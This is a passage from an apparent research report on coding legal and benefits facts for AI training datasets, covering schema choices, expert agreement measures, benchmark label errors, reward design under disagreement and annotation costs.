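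The experts' record for Ana has one entry per household member, so their judgment about the cousin shows only as a missing entry. The schema could instead record smaller facts, such as how many nights the cousin sleeps at the flat and whether they share meals with Ana. The statute encoding would then determine who is a member, and one record could be used for several programs that define a household differently. But someone would have to write the definition as code, which is hard when the law leaves the term vague. Smaller facts seem the better choice where a regulation spells out the test, as the food assistance rules largely do. Where there is no such test, it is more honest to have an expert enter the judgment directly.

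Coders also need to know how much they may infer from the text. They can safely code "weekdays" as five nights a week, but the guideline should rule out plausible guesses, such as that someone who sleeps in the flat also eats there. Coders need to know the program's own assumptions too. If a benefits program copied SARA's assumption that events without a recorded end continue, it would treat a cousin who arrived in March and left in May as still living with Ana in December unless someone coded the departure.

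A fact missing from a story may be unknown rather than false. Ana's story doesn't mention meals, and under the closed-world assumption a missing entry about meals means that she and her cousin don't eat together. That could decide a claim for food assistance based on something nobody asked her. The simplest remedy is to let coders enter "unknown" as a value and have the program stop or ask a question when it reaches one. This is easy to add at the start, but adding it later would mean rereading every story to find out which blanks were deliberate.

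Legal conclusions in a story are awkward in a different way. When a SARA story says that Alice's taxable income for 2017 is $22,895, the record contains this entry:

```
s63("Alice",2017,22895,_)
```

`s63` is the name of the program's rule for section 63, which defines taxable income, so the program treats the statement as if it had calculated the amount itself. This is fine in an exercise whose author decides what is true. But if Ana writes on her form that her household has two people, she is interpreting a legal term. A coder should record that as her claim and still code the underlying facts, because the next applicant may use "household" to mean everyone who has a key to the home.

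Repeated events can dominate the F1 score. The cousin sleeps at the flat about 260 nights a year. If a schema treated each night as an event with a person, a place and a date, the way SARA treats Bob's yearly income, the cousin alone would take up about 1,040 entries. Leaving out Ana's daughter would then barely change F1. A single entry with a frequency avoids this and matches the story much more closely.

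If a category is still contested after all this, the guideline must impose one answer, accept either, or leave the entry out of the reward. The experts in Ana's case imposed one answer, which left the cousin out. That is reasonable if an agency has a policy to enforce, provided that the coders write down the reason. The next coder, who may be looking at a father who stays from Friday to Sunday, can use a written reason such as "A bed on weekdays does not make someone a member" but gets no guidance from a missing line. If the agency has no policy and good lawyers disagree, accepting either answer is safer than training a model to prefer whichever one the first coder picked.

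Finally, a reviewer needs to compare the coded facts with the story line by line, ideally before seeing the program's output. In 2020, SARA's law professor vetted the stories, but that would not have helped with Ana's case, because her story is coherent. Running the program would not help either, because the benefit it calculates is 100 with or without the cousin.

Under a guideline of this kind, the part of Ana's record that deals with the cousin might read:

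```
sleeps_at(cousin, flat, nights_per_week(5)).   % stated
shares_meals(cousin, ana, unknown).            % story does not tell
household_member(cousin, no).                  % expert judgment
```

These three lines show a reviewer that the coder noticed the cousin, what the story supports, and where the legal judgment begins. A program that defines a household differently can start from the first two lines and ignore the last.

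### Benefits tools without gold facts

Developers of benefits tools have faced the same translation problem as developers of tax tools, and most of the design is similar. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for staff at organizations that help people with mental health and substance use problems and that are run by people who have had such problems themselves. In its benefits module, GPT-4 extracts details such as age, monthly income and total savings from a description of the client. Formulas that the developers wrote by hand from government websites then assess which benefits the client is likely to get. The developers used formulas because a language model asked directly about eligibility can give outdated or incorrect information.

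The formulas protect against wrong rules but not against wrong inputs. One of the scenarios in the evaluation concerns a 19-year-old in temporary housing who works a construction job and has no ID. The description gives his age, but it doesn't mention savings or say how much he earns, though he evidently has an income. A system that filled in zero for either amount could wrongly tell him that he qualifies for a benefit. Mo and colleagues asked staff and clients whether the tool was easy to use and gave useful information, and they checked the quality of the resources it recommended. These are sensible checks before putting a tool into service, but they don't measure how often the extracted facts are right.

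Other evaluations begin after this step. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) test a rule engine built by their own company, Aethis, on 225 scenarios. The rules come from UK immigration law, an invented statute on spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. The engine agrees with the formal version of the rules every time, which Simpson and colleagues say follows from executing the rules as written. The scenarios test whether a system can combine several conditions and nested exceptions once it has a "typed input", meaning data already in the form the rules expect. This is a fair test of rule application, but it leaves out the work of putting the facts into that form, which is what Ana's cousin makes difficult.

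The project closest to a benefits dataset concerns CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance program. A county that refuses or ends someone's benefits must send a notice explaining why. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) check whether such explanations are consistent with the state's regulations. They took 50 decisions from a public registry of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Scripts extracted the county's explanation, the outcome and the facts of each case. A language model translated the regulations and explanations into logic, and a solver checked the two for contradictions.

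The researchers created examples of bad explanations by reversing the outcome of each case and keeping the explanation the same. An explanation that someone earns too much can't justify granting the benefit, so the solver should reject the pairing. This setup needs no expert coding because the right verdict is known in advance. Without that coding, however, it can't show whether the scripts extracted the right facts. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that extraction errors can carry over into the verification.

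Their own worked example shows how that could go unnoticed. A man in San Diego County lived alone, worked part-time at Target and received unemployment benefits. The county calculated his monthly income as $2,678.41 and ended his food assistance. The researchers coded the gross income limit as $2,082. In the hearing decision, that is the limit for households with a special status called modified categorical eligibility, while the county's final calculation uses the ordinary limit of $1,354. His income was above both, so the solver accepts the explanation either way. For someone with a monthly income of $1,700, the choice of limit could decide the result. It is arguable which limit belongs in the record, since the decision discusses both, and the solver's verdict doesn't help settle that.

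The same decision contains judgments that look like plain facts. It states that the household "consists of one person", so someone coding the case can simply copy the household size, which an expert would have to decide in Ana's case. The county calculated the man's wages as $728.11 a month by assuming he worked 14 hours a week at $12 an hour and multiplying his two-weekly pay by 2.167. Under the state's rules, only income that the household can reasonably anticipate counts, and he testified that his unemployment benefits might end that month. A script that copies the county's income figure of $2,678.41 therefore also copies its prediction of what he would receive.

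None of these papers describes a set of benefits stories with facts that experts have coded as correct. The hearing decisions would be a promising source for one because they are public and contain real testimony, the relevant regulations and an official outcome. The dataset's builders would have to remove the official findings, keep what the claimant and the county said, and ask experts to code those statements. The collection would lean heavily toward disputes, since people who accept a county's decision don't ask for a hearing. That may be an advantage for learning to characterize facts, because SARA already has plenty of stories with undisputed facts, such as who lives in a house.

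## How far experts agree on the coding

Experts who coded hearing decisions would face many questions like the one about Ana's cousin, and they might answer them differently. SARA provides no estimate of how often this would happen, since none of the papers on it appears to report whether two people who independently coded the same story recorded the same facts. Its makers coded the stories three times, but they changed the rules each time, so the differences between versions are weak evidence of how often coders disagree.

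The closest evidence comes from lawyers who labeled court decisions, preparers who each prepared tax returns for the same invented client, and officials who rechecked each other's benefit decisions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can flatter them, because two people who nearly always answer "yes" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the stories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

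```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two experts read 100 stories about families with a regular guest, and each decides whether the guest is a household member:

| | Expert B: yes | Expert B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: yes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert A: no | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 80 of the 100 stories, so raw agreement is 0.80. Each says "yes" 80% of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say "yes" in 64% of stories and "no" in 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. It is low because they agree on only 10 of the 30 stories where at least one of them says "no". If they had agreed on 40 "yes" stories and 40 "no" stories, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60.

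A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers call values from 0.2 to 0.4 fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels, and one version applies to marked passages of text.

Kappa suits yes/no questions better than whole records, because calculating it requires the number of items both annotators left out, and there is no natural way to count the facts that neither recorded. A simpler option is to compute F1 between the two experts' records. If one expert lists Ana's cousin and the other doesn't, the F1 is 0.86, whichever record is treated as the gold one. This score is also a useful benchmark for a model. If a model matches one expert's records much better than a second expert does, it has probably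 learned some of the first expert's habits.

Small disagreements add up over a record. If two experts agree on 95% of individual facts and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 20-fact record only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% agreement, the figure is 82%. If disagreements aren't independent, the share of matching records at 95% agreement could be anywhere from zero, if every record contained exactly one disagreement, to 95%, if the disagreements were all concentrated in a few records. Real disagreements probably cluster to some extent, because one decision about who belongs to a household can change several entries. Even so, a reward that requires the whole record to match would often penalize a model for differences that two experts would also have.

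### Lawyers labeling court decisions

Braun's *I beg to differ* (2023) surveys how the creators of legal datasets deal with disagreement between annotators. Across 29 publications, the average was 0.76 for Cohen's kappa and about 0.68 for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. These averages are probably too high, since many projects use a single annotator or don't report agreement. Braun also found that papers often explain little about how the first annotations became the gold standard, so readers can't easily judge how reliable it is.

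Agreement can be much lower on questions of characterization. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two researchers trained in French civil law read 1,015 pairs of a court passage and a legal article and decided whether the passage applied the article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.33. The example above had a similar kappa, 0.38, despite much higher raw agreement. "Yes" and "no" were about equally common in the French data, so less agreement was expected by chance. A third researcher decided the 339 disputed pairs. The researchers connect the pattern of disputes to Hart's distinction between a rule's clear core and its uncertain penumbra, which suggests that better-trained annotators would still disagree about some of the pairs.

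The lowest figures come from European Court of Human Rights cases. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023), two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases. For each right that the applicant said the state had violated, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across the resulting 76 pairs of highlighted texts, kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 pairs reached moderate agreement.

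Comparing highlighted text probably makes experts look further apart than they would be when coding facts. Cases averaged about 2,800 words, and the experts could highlight as much as they liked. One highlighted an average of 485 words per case and the other 373. Two lawyers who rely on the same event but highlight different sentences about it count as disagreeing, while a schema would have them both fill in the same entry. But the experts also told the researchers that they may have picked the same facts and still read them differently, and highlighting can't capture that kind of disagreement.

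The researchers could have prevented some of the disagreement. The experts agreed less when the court's database had left out a secondary allegation, and when the case concerned the right to a fair trial, which has many parts that the task did not separate. Average kappa was 0.09 instead of 0.28 in one of these groups and 0.15 instead of 0.26 in the other. Kappa also tended to be lower when the facts had more paragraphs. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from an underspecified task.

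Practice also improves agreement. For *VECHR*, Xu, Staufer and colleagues (2023) labeled court cases by the type of vulnerability that the judges had recognized, such as being a migrant or a prisoner. Two annotators labeled 20 cases, compared their answers with those of the legal scholar who had devised the categories, and then repeated this with another 20. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.39 in the first round to 0.64 in the second. Each annotator then labeled 141 new cases alone, because having two people read every case would have taken too long. The 0.64 therefore applies only to the second practice round, and the annotators' agreement on the later cases is unknown.

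*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) describes a similar process for labeling styles of judicial reasoning. Each week, the team calculated agreement, discussed the most difficult paragraphs, and revised its codebook. The team left out everything annotators had labeled before agreement reached a decent level.

High agreement after this kind of training shows that annotators have learned a shared convention, but not that lawyers outside the project would code the story the same way. Consistency is a large part of what matters for a reward, because a model can't learn from inconsistent coding. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) suggests that annotators had identified several valid interpretations of the same provisions. Training them all to choose one interpretation would raise kappa, but the others would still be valid.

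### Tax preparers with the same client

A tax return is much closer to a set of coded facts than a highlighted judgment is, because someone has to fill in fixed entries from a client's story. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, has tested how consistently paid preparers do this. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), investigators posing as taxpayers took one of two invented stories to each of 19 offices of commercial preparation chains. Ten visits involved a waitress with unreported cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. The other nine involved a married mechanic with income from side jobs.

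GAO checked the correct returns with congressional tax experts and told its investigators how to answer questions so that every preparer would hear the same facts. Only two preparers arrived at the right refund. The waitress was due $3,804, but preparers calculated refunds for her ranging from $3,752 to $7,522.

Agreement varied widely between entries. All ten preparers correctly chose the standard deduction for the waitress. Seven counted one child toward her Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to workers on low incomes, and three counted both, so two of these returns picked at random would agree on the number of children 53% of the time. Only three preparers included any cash tips, and one of those had the right amount.

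The visits also show that such figures reflect more than disagreement over coding. One preparer asked how much time the waitress's older child spent with her and learned that the child stayed on weekends. After talking to the office manager, the preparer told her she could claim the child if nobody else did. The preparer had the right fact but got the law wrong, because the child must live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. Two other preparers evidently knew that the mechanic's side income mattered, because they showed him what his refund would be with and without it, but they then left it out.

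Preparers also reached the right entry for the wrong reason, a human form of spurious success. All 19 correctly claimed no credit for child care. The mechanic didn't qualify because he and his wife had paid for child care while they ran errands, not while they worked. But many told him the problem was the provider's missing Social Security number. If he had come back with the number, they might have claimed a credit he wasn't due.

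GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) describes an earlier round of 19 visits, in which preparers claimed an ineligible child in five of the ten cases where the question arose. The congressional experts who helped with that study cautioned that a preparer could reasonably disagree with them on some points. GAO called its own returns correct but acknowledged that the tax authority and the courts have the final say. Neither study covered law firms or accountancy firms, and 19 visits in one metropolitan area are too few to estimate an error rate for the industry. But the visits do show that, even in tax, preparers given identical facts and fixed entries to fill in can produce different records.

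### Second reviews in food assistance

The federal food assistance program, SNAP, has a permanent system for checking its decisions. According to the US Department of Agriculture's page *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the department reviews about half of those again. Reviewers verify the household's circumstances from several sources and interview its members. Each year, then, two reviewers consider the same questions about income and household membership for roughly 25,000 households.

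The paired reviews would be very good evidence on coding if the department released them entry by entry, with names removed. The department uses them to calculate a payment error rate. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organization, explains that the department combines the state and federal findings with weighted statistical methods. Two reviewers can disagree about a household member without changing the payment, as with Ana, and the error rate would miss that disagreement.

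A mismatch between a reviewer and the original caseworker is even harder to interpret. *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, from APHSA, an association of public human services agencies, explains that a review can happen months later and use information the caseworker never had, so a decision that was correct at the time can later count as an error. It also mentions a tolerance of $58 a month for small discrepancies. Comparing the state and federal reviews is better, but the federal reviewer is checking an existing finding, which may make agreement more likely. Some disputes go to arbitration, which is among the procedures that USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) proposed to change.

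### Why two records differ

Kappa measures how much annotators disagree but says nothing about the cause, and the right response depends on the cause. In Ana's case, two records could differ for at least four reasons:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A coder reads "weekdays" as "weekends" | Correct the entry |
| Missing information | The story doesn't mention shared meals, and one coder guesses | Ask Ana, or enter "unknown" |
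| Unclear guideline | One coder enters the daughter as "daughter", the other as "child" | Add a rule and recode |
| Open legal question | Both know all the facts and disagree about whether five nights a week is enough | Set a policy, or keep both answers |

Researchers classify annotator disagreement in different ways. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes one classification that separates noise from subjective disagreement and counts ambiguity as noise, along with carelessness and missing information. That doesn't work well for law, where ambiguity may be deliberate. Xu and colleagues note that the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights kept its language abstract so that courts could apply it to a wide range of situations.

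*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) has real examples of all four causes. It audits nine public benchmarks that test whether a system can apply written rules to individual cases. Xiao and Cai compared the reference answers with the rules and facts, and ran the programs behind them. Language models helped with the reading, no legal experts took part, and Xiao and Cai chose many of the cases because they looked suspicious. The audit therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often.

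The DeonticBench benchmark pairs each legal case with a reference program that contains the coded facts and rules. In one immigration case, the government mailed a notice on 9 November 2023 asking someone to appear on 11 December. The program records the appearance date, 11 December, as the mailing date. This is a plain error, but the program still returns the expected decision.

Xiao and Cai looked at 618 of these programs, 376 of which use SARA's cases, and found discrepancies in 20. All 618 had passed the benchmark's check on the final answer. In one tax case, the program counts Alice's father as her dependent twice and omits Alice's own exemption. Each exemption is $2,000, so the two mistakes cancel out and the total is still the correct $4,000. Training a model on this program as a gold record would teach it both mistakes.

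A scoring error can also look like a disagreement about the facts. Another benchmark, LegalBench, uses SARA's tax questions with a scorer that deletes decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. The scorer accepted 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models. After Xiao and Cai repaired it, it accepted 87 to 91 of the same 96 answers from each model.

Missing information explains a conflict between two labels in ShARC, a dataset in which a model either answers a question about a rule or asks for more details. In two examples with identical visible text, someone who lives in Minnesota and plans to study nursing asks whether they qualify for a program for Native American students. The expected response is "No" in the first example, and in the second it is to ask whether the person is Native American. The first example includes a note that the person is not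 Native American, but the model never sees it. Based on the visible facts, asking seems the better response.

The audit's example of an unclear guideline is a question about airline baggage. A first-class passenger can check two bags on better terms, but the task doesn't say which two. Depending on the choice, the total cost can be $1,019 or $949. The reference answer uses the cheaper option, which a passenger would prefer, but a different choice would not break any rule in the task. One more sentence in the instructions would remove the ambiguity.

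A dataset's makers could not settle the last example by instruction, at least as a matter of law. A masseur in Illinois owes money and wants to keep a massage table from creditors. State law protects the tools of a person's trade, but the same section ends by limiting its protections to property for personal rather than business use. A massage table in a licensed practice is plainly business property, yet it would be odd to protect the tools of a trade only if the owner doesn't use them for that trade. Xiao and Cai leave the question open, and two careful experts could well code it differently.

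### Identical cases with opposite labels

The audit's clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from PolicyGuardBench, in which a model reads a policy and a summary of what a software agent did on a website, then decides whether the agent violated the policy. Xiao and Cai searched its 59,997 records for identical inputs and found 279 groups, containing 780 records, in which identical inputs had opposite labels. In one pair, the policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before clicking a certain link when the risk is high. The 18 recorded actions are the same, word for word, but one record is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

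A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get some of these wrong. The test set in the stricter version of the benchmark has 60 such groups. Counting the less common labels in each group gives at least 61 unavoidable errors, about 0.5% of the 11,545 test records, so they would barely change a score. The conflicts might come from careless labeling, or the summaries might omit a detail that distinguished the original cases. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right, so it includes no corrected labels.

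The check is easy to run, but it only finds cases that match exactly. In ShARC it found two conflicting groups among more than 32,000 records, and it would miss two stories that describe the same household in different words. A collection of gold mappings probably contains few exact duplicates. Its makers could create duplicates by having a second expert code a sample of the stories, without saying which ones. They could then compare the two records to see how much the experts disagree, and ask the experts about each difference to learn why.

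Errors in reference facts can do harm when a model sees them. Xiao and Cai tested this with a bankruptcy benchmark that supplies some amounts as steps already solved. Many of the supplied amounts were too low, because the benchmark's program had applied an allowance once where its own annotations permitted it twice. The researchers asked three models how much property would remain unprotected in 69 cases:

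| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

The faulty amounts caused Haiku to lose 18 correct answers but had little effect on the other two models. All three did best with no help. The test used one response per case and put the amounts in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about training. It does suggest that adding gold facts to a prompt can reduce accuracy when they contain mistakes.

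### Settling on a gold entry

Most projects settle disagreements through adjudication. In the French study, the third lawyer decided one in three labels. When there are only two possible labels, a third person's decision always creates a two-to-one majority, so adjudication gives the same result as a majority vote. The advantage of adjudication is that the third person can examine the dispute and explain the decision.

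*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, sets out a procedure for handling disagreements between annotators. Two annotators work without seeing each other's results. They resolve routine differences by discussion and record the reason. If they disagree about a core concept, the project lead or an expert decides, and the case goes into a file of difficult issues.

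A majority vote is simpler and works well if the annotators make unrelated mistakes, but it fails when most of them make the same one. Seven of the ten preparers left out the waitress's cash tips entirely, so a vote would have produced a gold record without them. Four of the returns had the same $654 overpayment as a result. Chain preparers are not the experts one would hire for a dataset, but lawyers trained in the same office can also share a mistake.

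Keeping every annotator's label avoids having to choose between them. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) had an arbiter resolve every disagreement, then published all the original labels alongside the final ones. This seems the best default, because the labels already exist and later users can treat them however suits their task. The labels are much more useful with the annotators' reasons attached, because without them a two-to-one split over Ana's cousin might mean that the law is unclear or that one expert was tired.

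Experts could also be allowed to enter "undetermined" when the facts are clear but the law doesn't settle the question. An "unknown" can be replaced by asking Ana about meals, but asking her more questions won't resolve an "undetermined". Experts may use this option to avoid difficult decisions, and a model may learn to do the same. Requiring a written argument for each side would discourage both.

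Sometimes the rules permit more than one answer. Xiao and Cai mention a procedure for handling fake web traffic in which suspension is the default for medium-risk cases, but an investigator may choose a warning instead. The benchmark records a suspension in 50 of these cases and a warning in 39. A system would lose credit whenever it chose the other permitted answer. Unless the file explains why the investigator chose one over the other, the reward function should give credit for both.

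### Rewards when experts disagree

Suppose that in another story Ana's father stays with her and her daughter four nights a week. Two of three experts count him as a household member. A natural idea is to reward each answer by the share of experts who gave it, so "yes" earns 2/3 and "no" earns 1/3. This looks as if it respects the disagreement, but a model earns the most by answering "yes" every time. If it says "yes" with probability p, its average reward is:

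```
2/3 × p + 1/3 × (1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3
```

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the model ends up fully confident in a disputed answer, just as it would if it were trained on the majority label.

A different reward asks the model to state the probability that an expert would say "yes", and subtracts the average squared error:

```
reward = 1 − [ 2/3 × (1 − p)² + 1/3 × p² ]
```

This is highest when p is 2/3, the actual share of experts:

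| Probability of "yes" | Share-of-experts reward | Squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The best and worst choices near the top differ only slightly, but in the right direction. Overconfidence makes the model somewhat worse.

Three experts are a very rough guide to what the profession thinks. If competent lawyers were evenly split on the father, three of them chosen at random would still agree unanimously a quarter of the time. A model that sees many similar stories can average out some of this noise but not mistakes the experts share, so the squared-error reward should be reserved for questions that the experts have marked as legally open. If the third expert misread "four nights" as "one night", a target of 2/3 would train the model to give an uncertain answer when the correct one is clear.

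A statute encoded in Prolog can't use a value of two-thirds for whether the father belongs to the household, but it can run twice, once with him included and once without. If Ana's income is 1,400, both runs award her 100, so the office can pay her without resolving the question. If her income is 1,700, she gets the allowance only if he counts, so the office should send her claim to a caseworker.

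## What the annotation costs

Second coders, adjudicators and written reasons all take expert time. The papers on SARA call manual coding costly but don't appear to report the hours it took or what anyone was paid. Other legal projects do give figures, and the largest concern contracts. Annotators on those contract projects mark passages or choose answers from a list, and no program has to run on the result, so coding facts for a statute encoding could cost much more or less per document.

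### Market values and actual payments

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 510 contracts in which law students marked every clause of 41 kinds, such as caps on liability. The paper values the dataset at over $2 million, based on 9,283 pages, at least four readings of each page, 5 to 10 minutes per reading, and $500 an hour. With four readings, that comes to about $1.5 million at 5 minutes each and $3.1 million at 10. The $500 rate is the low end of what large US law firms charge clients, not what the students earned.

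*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rate to value its dataset on merger agreements at over $5 million, for more than 10,000 hours of work. Its 36 annotators were all unpaid volunteers. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) estimates a cost of over $1 million for its ratings of how well contract clauses fit a lawyer's request, at $550 an hour for attorneys and $150 for everyone else. The attorneys actually worked for free, and the students earned $20 to $35 an hour.

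Several projects outside the US paid their annotators and report much smaller sums. For *CaseGen* (2025), five Chinese legal experts annotated the evidence behind court documents and received a fixed fee for each example that passed review. For *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trained workers linked evidence to facts in Chinese cases. For *LexPilot* (2026), two experts with master's degrees in law judged whether requests for legal advice contained enough information. Korean experts revised and evaluated questions drafted by GPT-4o for *KoBLEX* (2025). Thirty-nine legal experts wrote questions and reference answers for *PLawBench* (2026), which reports only an estimate.

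| Dataset | Time | Money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 5–10 minutes a page, four readings | over $2 million | estimated value |
| MAUD | over 10,000 hours | over $5 million | estimated value |
| ACORD | not stated | over $1 million | estimated value |
| *PLawBench* | 3 hours an item | over 100 RMB (about $14) an item | estimated labor cost |
| *CaseGen* | not stated | $5,475 for 500 examples | paid |
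| Shen and colleagues | 75 minutes a case | $4,246.90 for 453 cases | paid |
| *LexPilot* (one task) | 30 hours for 800 requests | $450 | paid, at $15 an hour |
| *KoBLEX* | 2.5 hours for 80 items | about $75 | paid |

Most of the gap comes from the hourly rate. Shen and colleagues paid about $7.50 an hour for 566 hours of work. At $500 an hour, the same work would cost about $283,000.

Cost per item can also mislead. Annotators individually rated only about 3,000 clauses for ACORD, at an estimated value of more than $300 each. The average is only about $8 across all of ACORD's more than 126,000 pairs of a request and a clause. Nearly all of those pairs got the lowest rating automatically because the clause came from an unrelated category.

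### The parts of the bill

Someone has to design the schema and write the guideline before coding starts. Figures for the hours this takes are hard to find, but CUAD's rules run to more than 100 pages. MAUD avoided part of the work because the American Bar Association had already appointed an attorney to write the questions. A statute encoding also reduces the work, since its inputs determine many of the fact types, but it doesn't settle how a coder should treat Ana's cousin.

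Training is also a fixed cost. The law students who worked on CUAD and MAUD each trained for 70 to 100 hours before labeling anything. At $100 an hour, training two coders for that long would cost $14,000 to $20,000, or $14 to $20 a story for 1,000 stories and $140 to $200 a story for 100. CaseGen's experts had several hours of training and five practice tasks, which seems closer to what a lawyer who already knows the field would need.

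Coding each case more than once multiplies the largest expense, annotators' time. *PROSLEX* (2026), an Indian dataset that links case facts to statutes, used two legal experts for each section of law and a senior expert to settle the final version. Its budget limited the collection to 250 cases per section. PLawBench omitted the usual duplicate labels and focused on whether the analysis was sound, because a legal question often has no single correct answer. In MAUD, teams of three students agreed on each answer and an experienced lawyer reviewed it. This took several people's time, but the project did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement between annotators, which independent coding would have produced.

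Adjudication costs depend on how many people must take part. MAUD's hardest questions went to a panel of three to five lawyers. At $200 an hour each, a 15-minute discussion costs $50 with one adjudicator and $200 with four.

Recoding is easy to leave out of a budget. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal benchmarks, excluded CUAD partly because its annotations seemed to need further review. Although each page was read four times, for instance, annotators had sometimes marked a company's name as the party to a contract and sometimes a longer phrase.

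Some changes in the law require much more recoding than others. If the legislature raises Ana's income limit from 1,500 to 1,600, the coded facts stay the same and the program only has to be rerun. If it redefines "household", someone must reread every story with a guest in it, unless the coders already recorded how many nights the guest stays and who shares meals.

Old versions of a schema also stay in use after it changes. Since 2023, SARA has dated yearly incomes to 1 January, but the 2026 prompt that Kordjamshidi and colleagues use for tax calculations still specifies 31 December.

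### An estimate for 1,000 stories

The following calculation rests on assumed times and rates. Two experts at $100 an hour each spend 30 minutes on every story, and an adjudicator at $200 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of 200 disputes:

```
first coding    1,000 × 0.50 hours × $100 =  $50,000
second coding   1,000 × 0.50 hours × $100 =  $50,000
adjudication      200 × 0.25 hours × $200 =  $10,000
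total                                       $110,000
```

Design, training and later recoding would add to this total. Thirty minutes is probably too long for one of SARA's four-sentence stories and too short for a hearing decision with testimony.

The assumed number of disputes may be too low. With 20-fact records and 95% agreement on each fact, as in the earlier example, about 640 of the 1,000 stories would contain a dispute, and adjudication would cost $32,000. Coding would still be the largest expense, so reducing the coding time per story would save more than speeding up adjudication.

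The obvious way to save money is to have the second expert code only a sample of the stories. If 200 stories are coded twice and the rate of disputes stays the same, the total falls to $62,000. But about 160 disputes in the other 800 stories would go unnoticed, and whatever the first expert wrote would become the gold entry.

It makes sense to code a few hundred of the 1,000 stories first, train on them, and check whether more would help before paying for the rest. On MAUD, a model trained on half the data scored about 16 points higher than one trained on 5%, and adding the other half raised the score by another 7.3 points. Those were small models from before the current generation, and the task was different.

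### Changing the numbers

Kordjamshidi and colleagues produced new gold mappings with very little expert work. They had GPT-5.2 change the numbers in SARA's stories by up to 30% and make the same changes in the Prolog facts. For example, if Alice's income goes from $326,332 to $380,000 in the story, it changes in the facts too. They then ran the statute encoding on the new facts to calculate the tax. For yes/no questions about amounts, they used the correct figure for the "yes" version and a figure 1% to 5% off for the "no" version.

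They also changed numbers in the law itself, again in both the English text and the program. For 172 stories whose questions need no calculation, such as whether someone is a dependent, the model only reworded the text, so the old facts and answers still applied. People checked the new rules and some of the new cases. The result, SARA+, has seven new test sets. Kordjamshidi and colleagues built it mainly to test models on stories they could not have memorized, but the method could also produce training data.

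Changing Ana's income by up to 30% in either direction gives incomes from 980 to 1,820. If the new incomes are spread evenly, about 38% of them are at or above 1,500, where counting the cousin changes the result. Even a reward based only on the answer would catch the mistake in those variants.

But the cousin still sleeps at the flat on weekdays in every variant, so a hundred variants contain only one decision about household membership. If the experts got that decision wrong, the mistake appears a hundred times. The method gives the model more practice in copying amounts but no new characterization problems.

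Some numbers also affect the legal judgment. If the cousin in Ana's story stays "five nights a week" and a script changes this to six, the expert's decision to leave the cousin out may no longer hold. Such numbers have to stay fixed unless the statute encoding itself determines their legal effect.

Rewording carries a similar risk. "Sleeps at the flat" and "lives at the flat" are close in ordinary English, but the second phrase nearly answers the legal question. For a separate test of memorization, Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave a model a list of tax terms it could not replace, such as "dependent" and "resident". Such a list protects the statute's vocabulary but not the everyday words that a characterization depends on.

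### Templates and small edits

An expert can go further by writing a template, which consists of a story with blanks for the names, amounts, type of guest and number of nights, and a matching record with the same blanks. A script then fills in both. Some builders of contract cases also use this method.

Filling in the blanks can produce situations nobody has judged, such as a husband who is home only two nights a week. Ten types of guest and seven possible numbers of nights make 70 combinations. At $100 an hour, having two experts spend 15 minutes each on every combination would cost $3,500, far less than coding 1,000 stories. But all the stories would have the same structure, so a model could learn to recognize the blanks without learning to read an ordinary account of someone's home life.

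MAUD's legal experts kept more of the original language. Some answers appeared in fewer than three contracts, so the experts made small changes to existing clauses until a rare answer became correct. In one example, they replaced a clause under which a buyer had no duty to sell assets with one that set a revenue limit of $50 million. An experienced attorney reviewed the edits, which produced 3,680 examples. The project used them for training and development but not for its final test.

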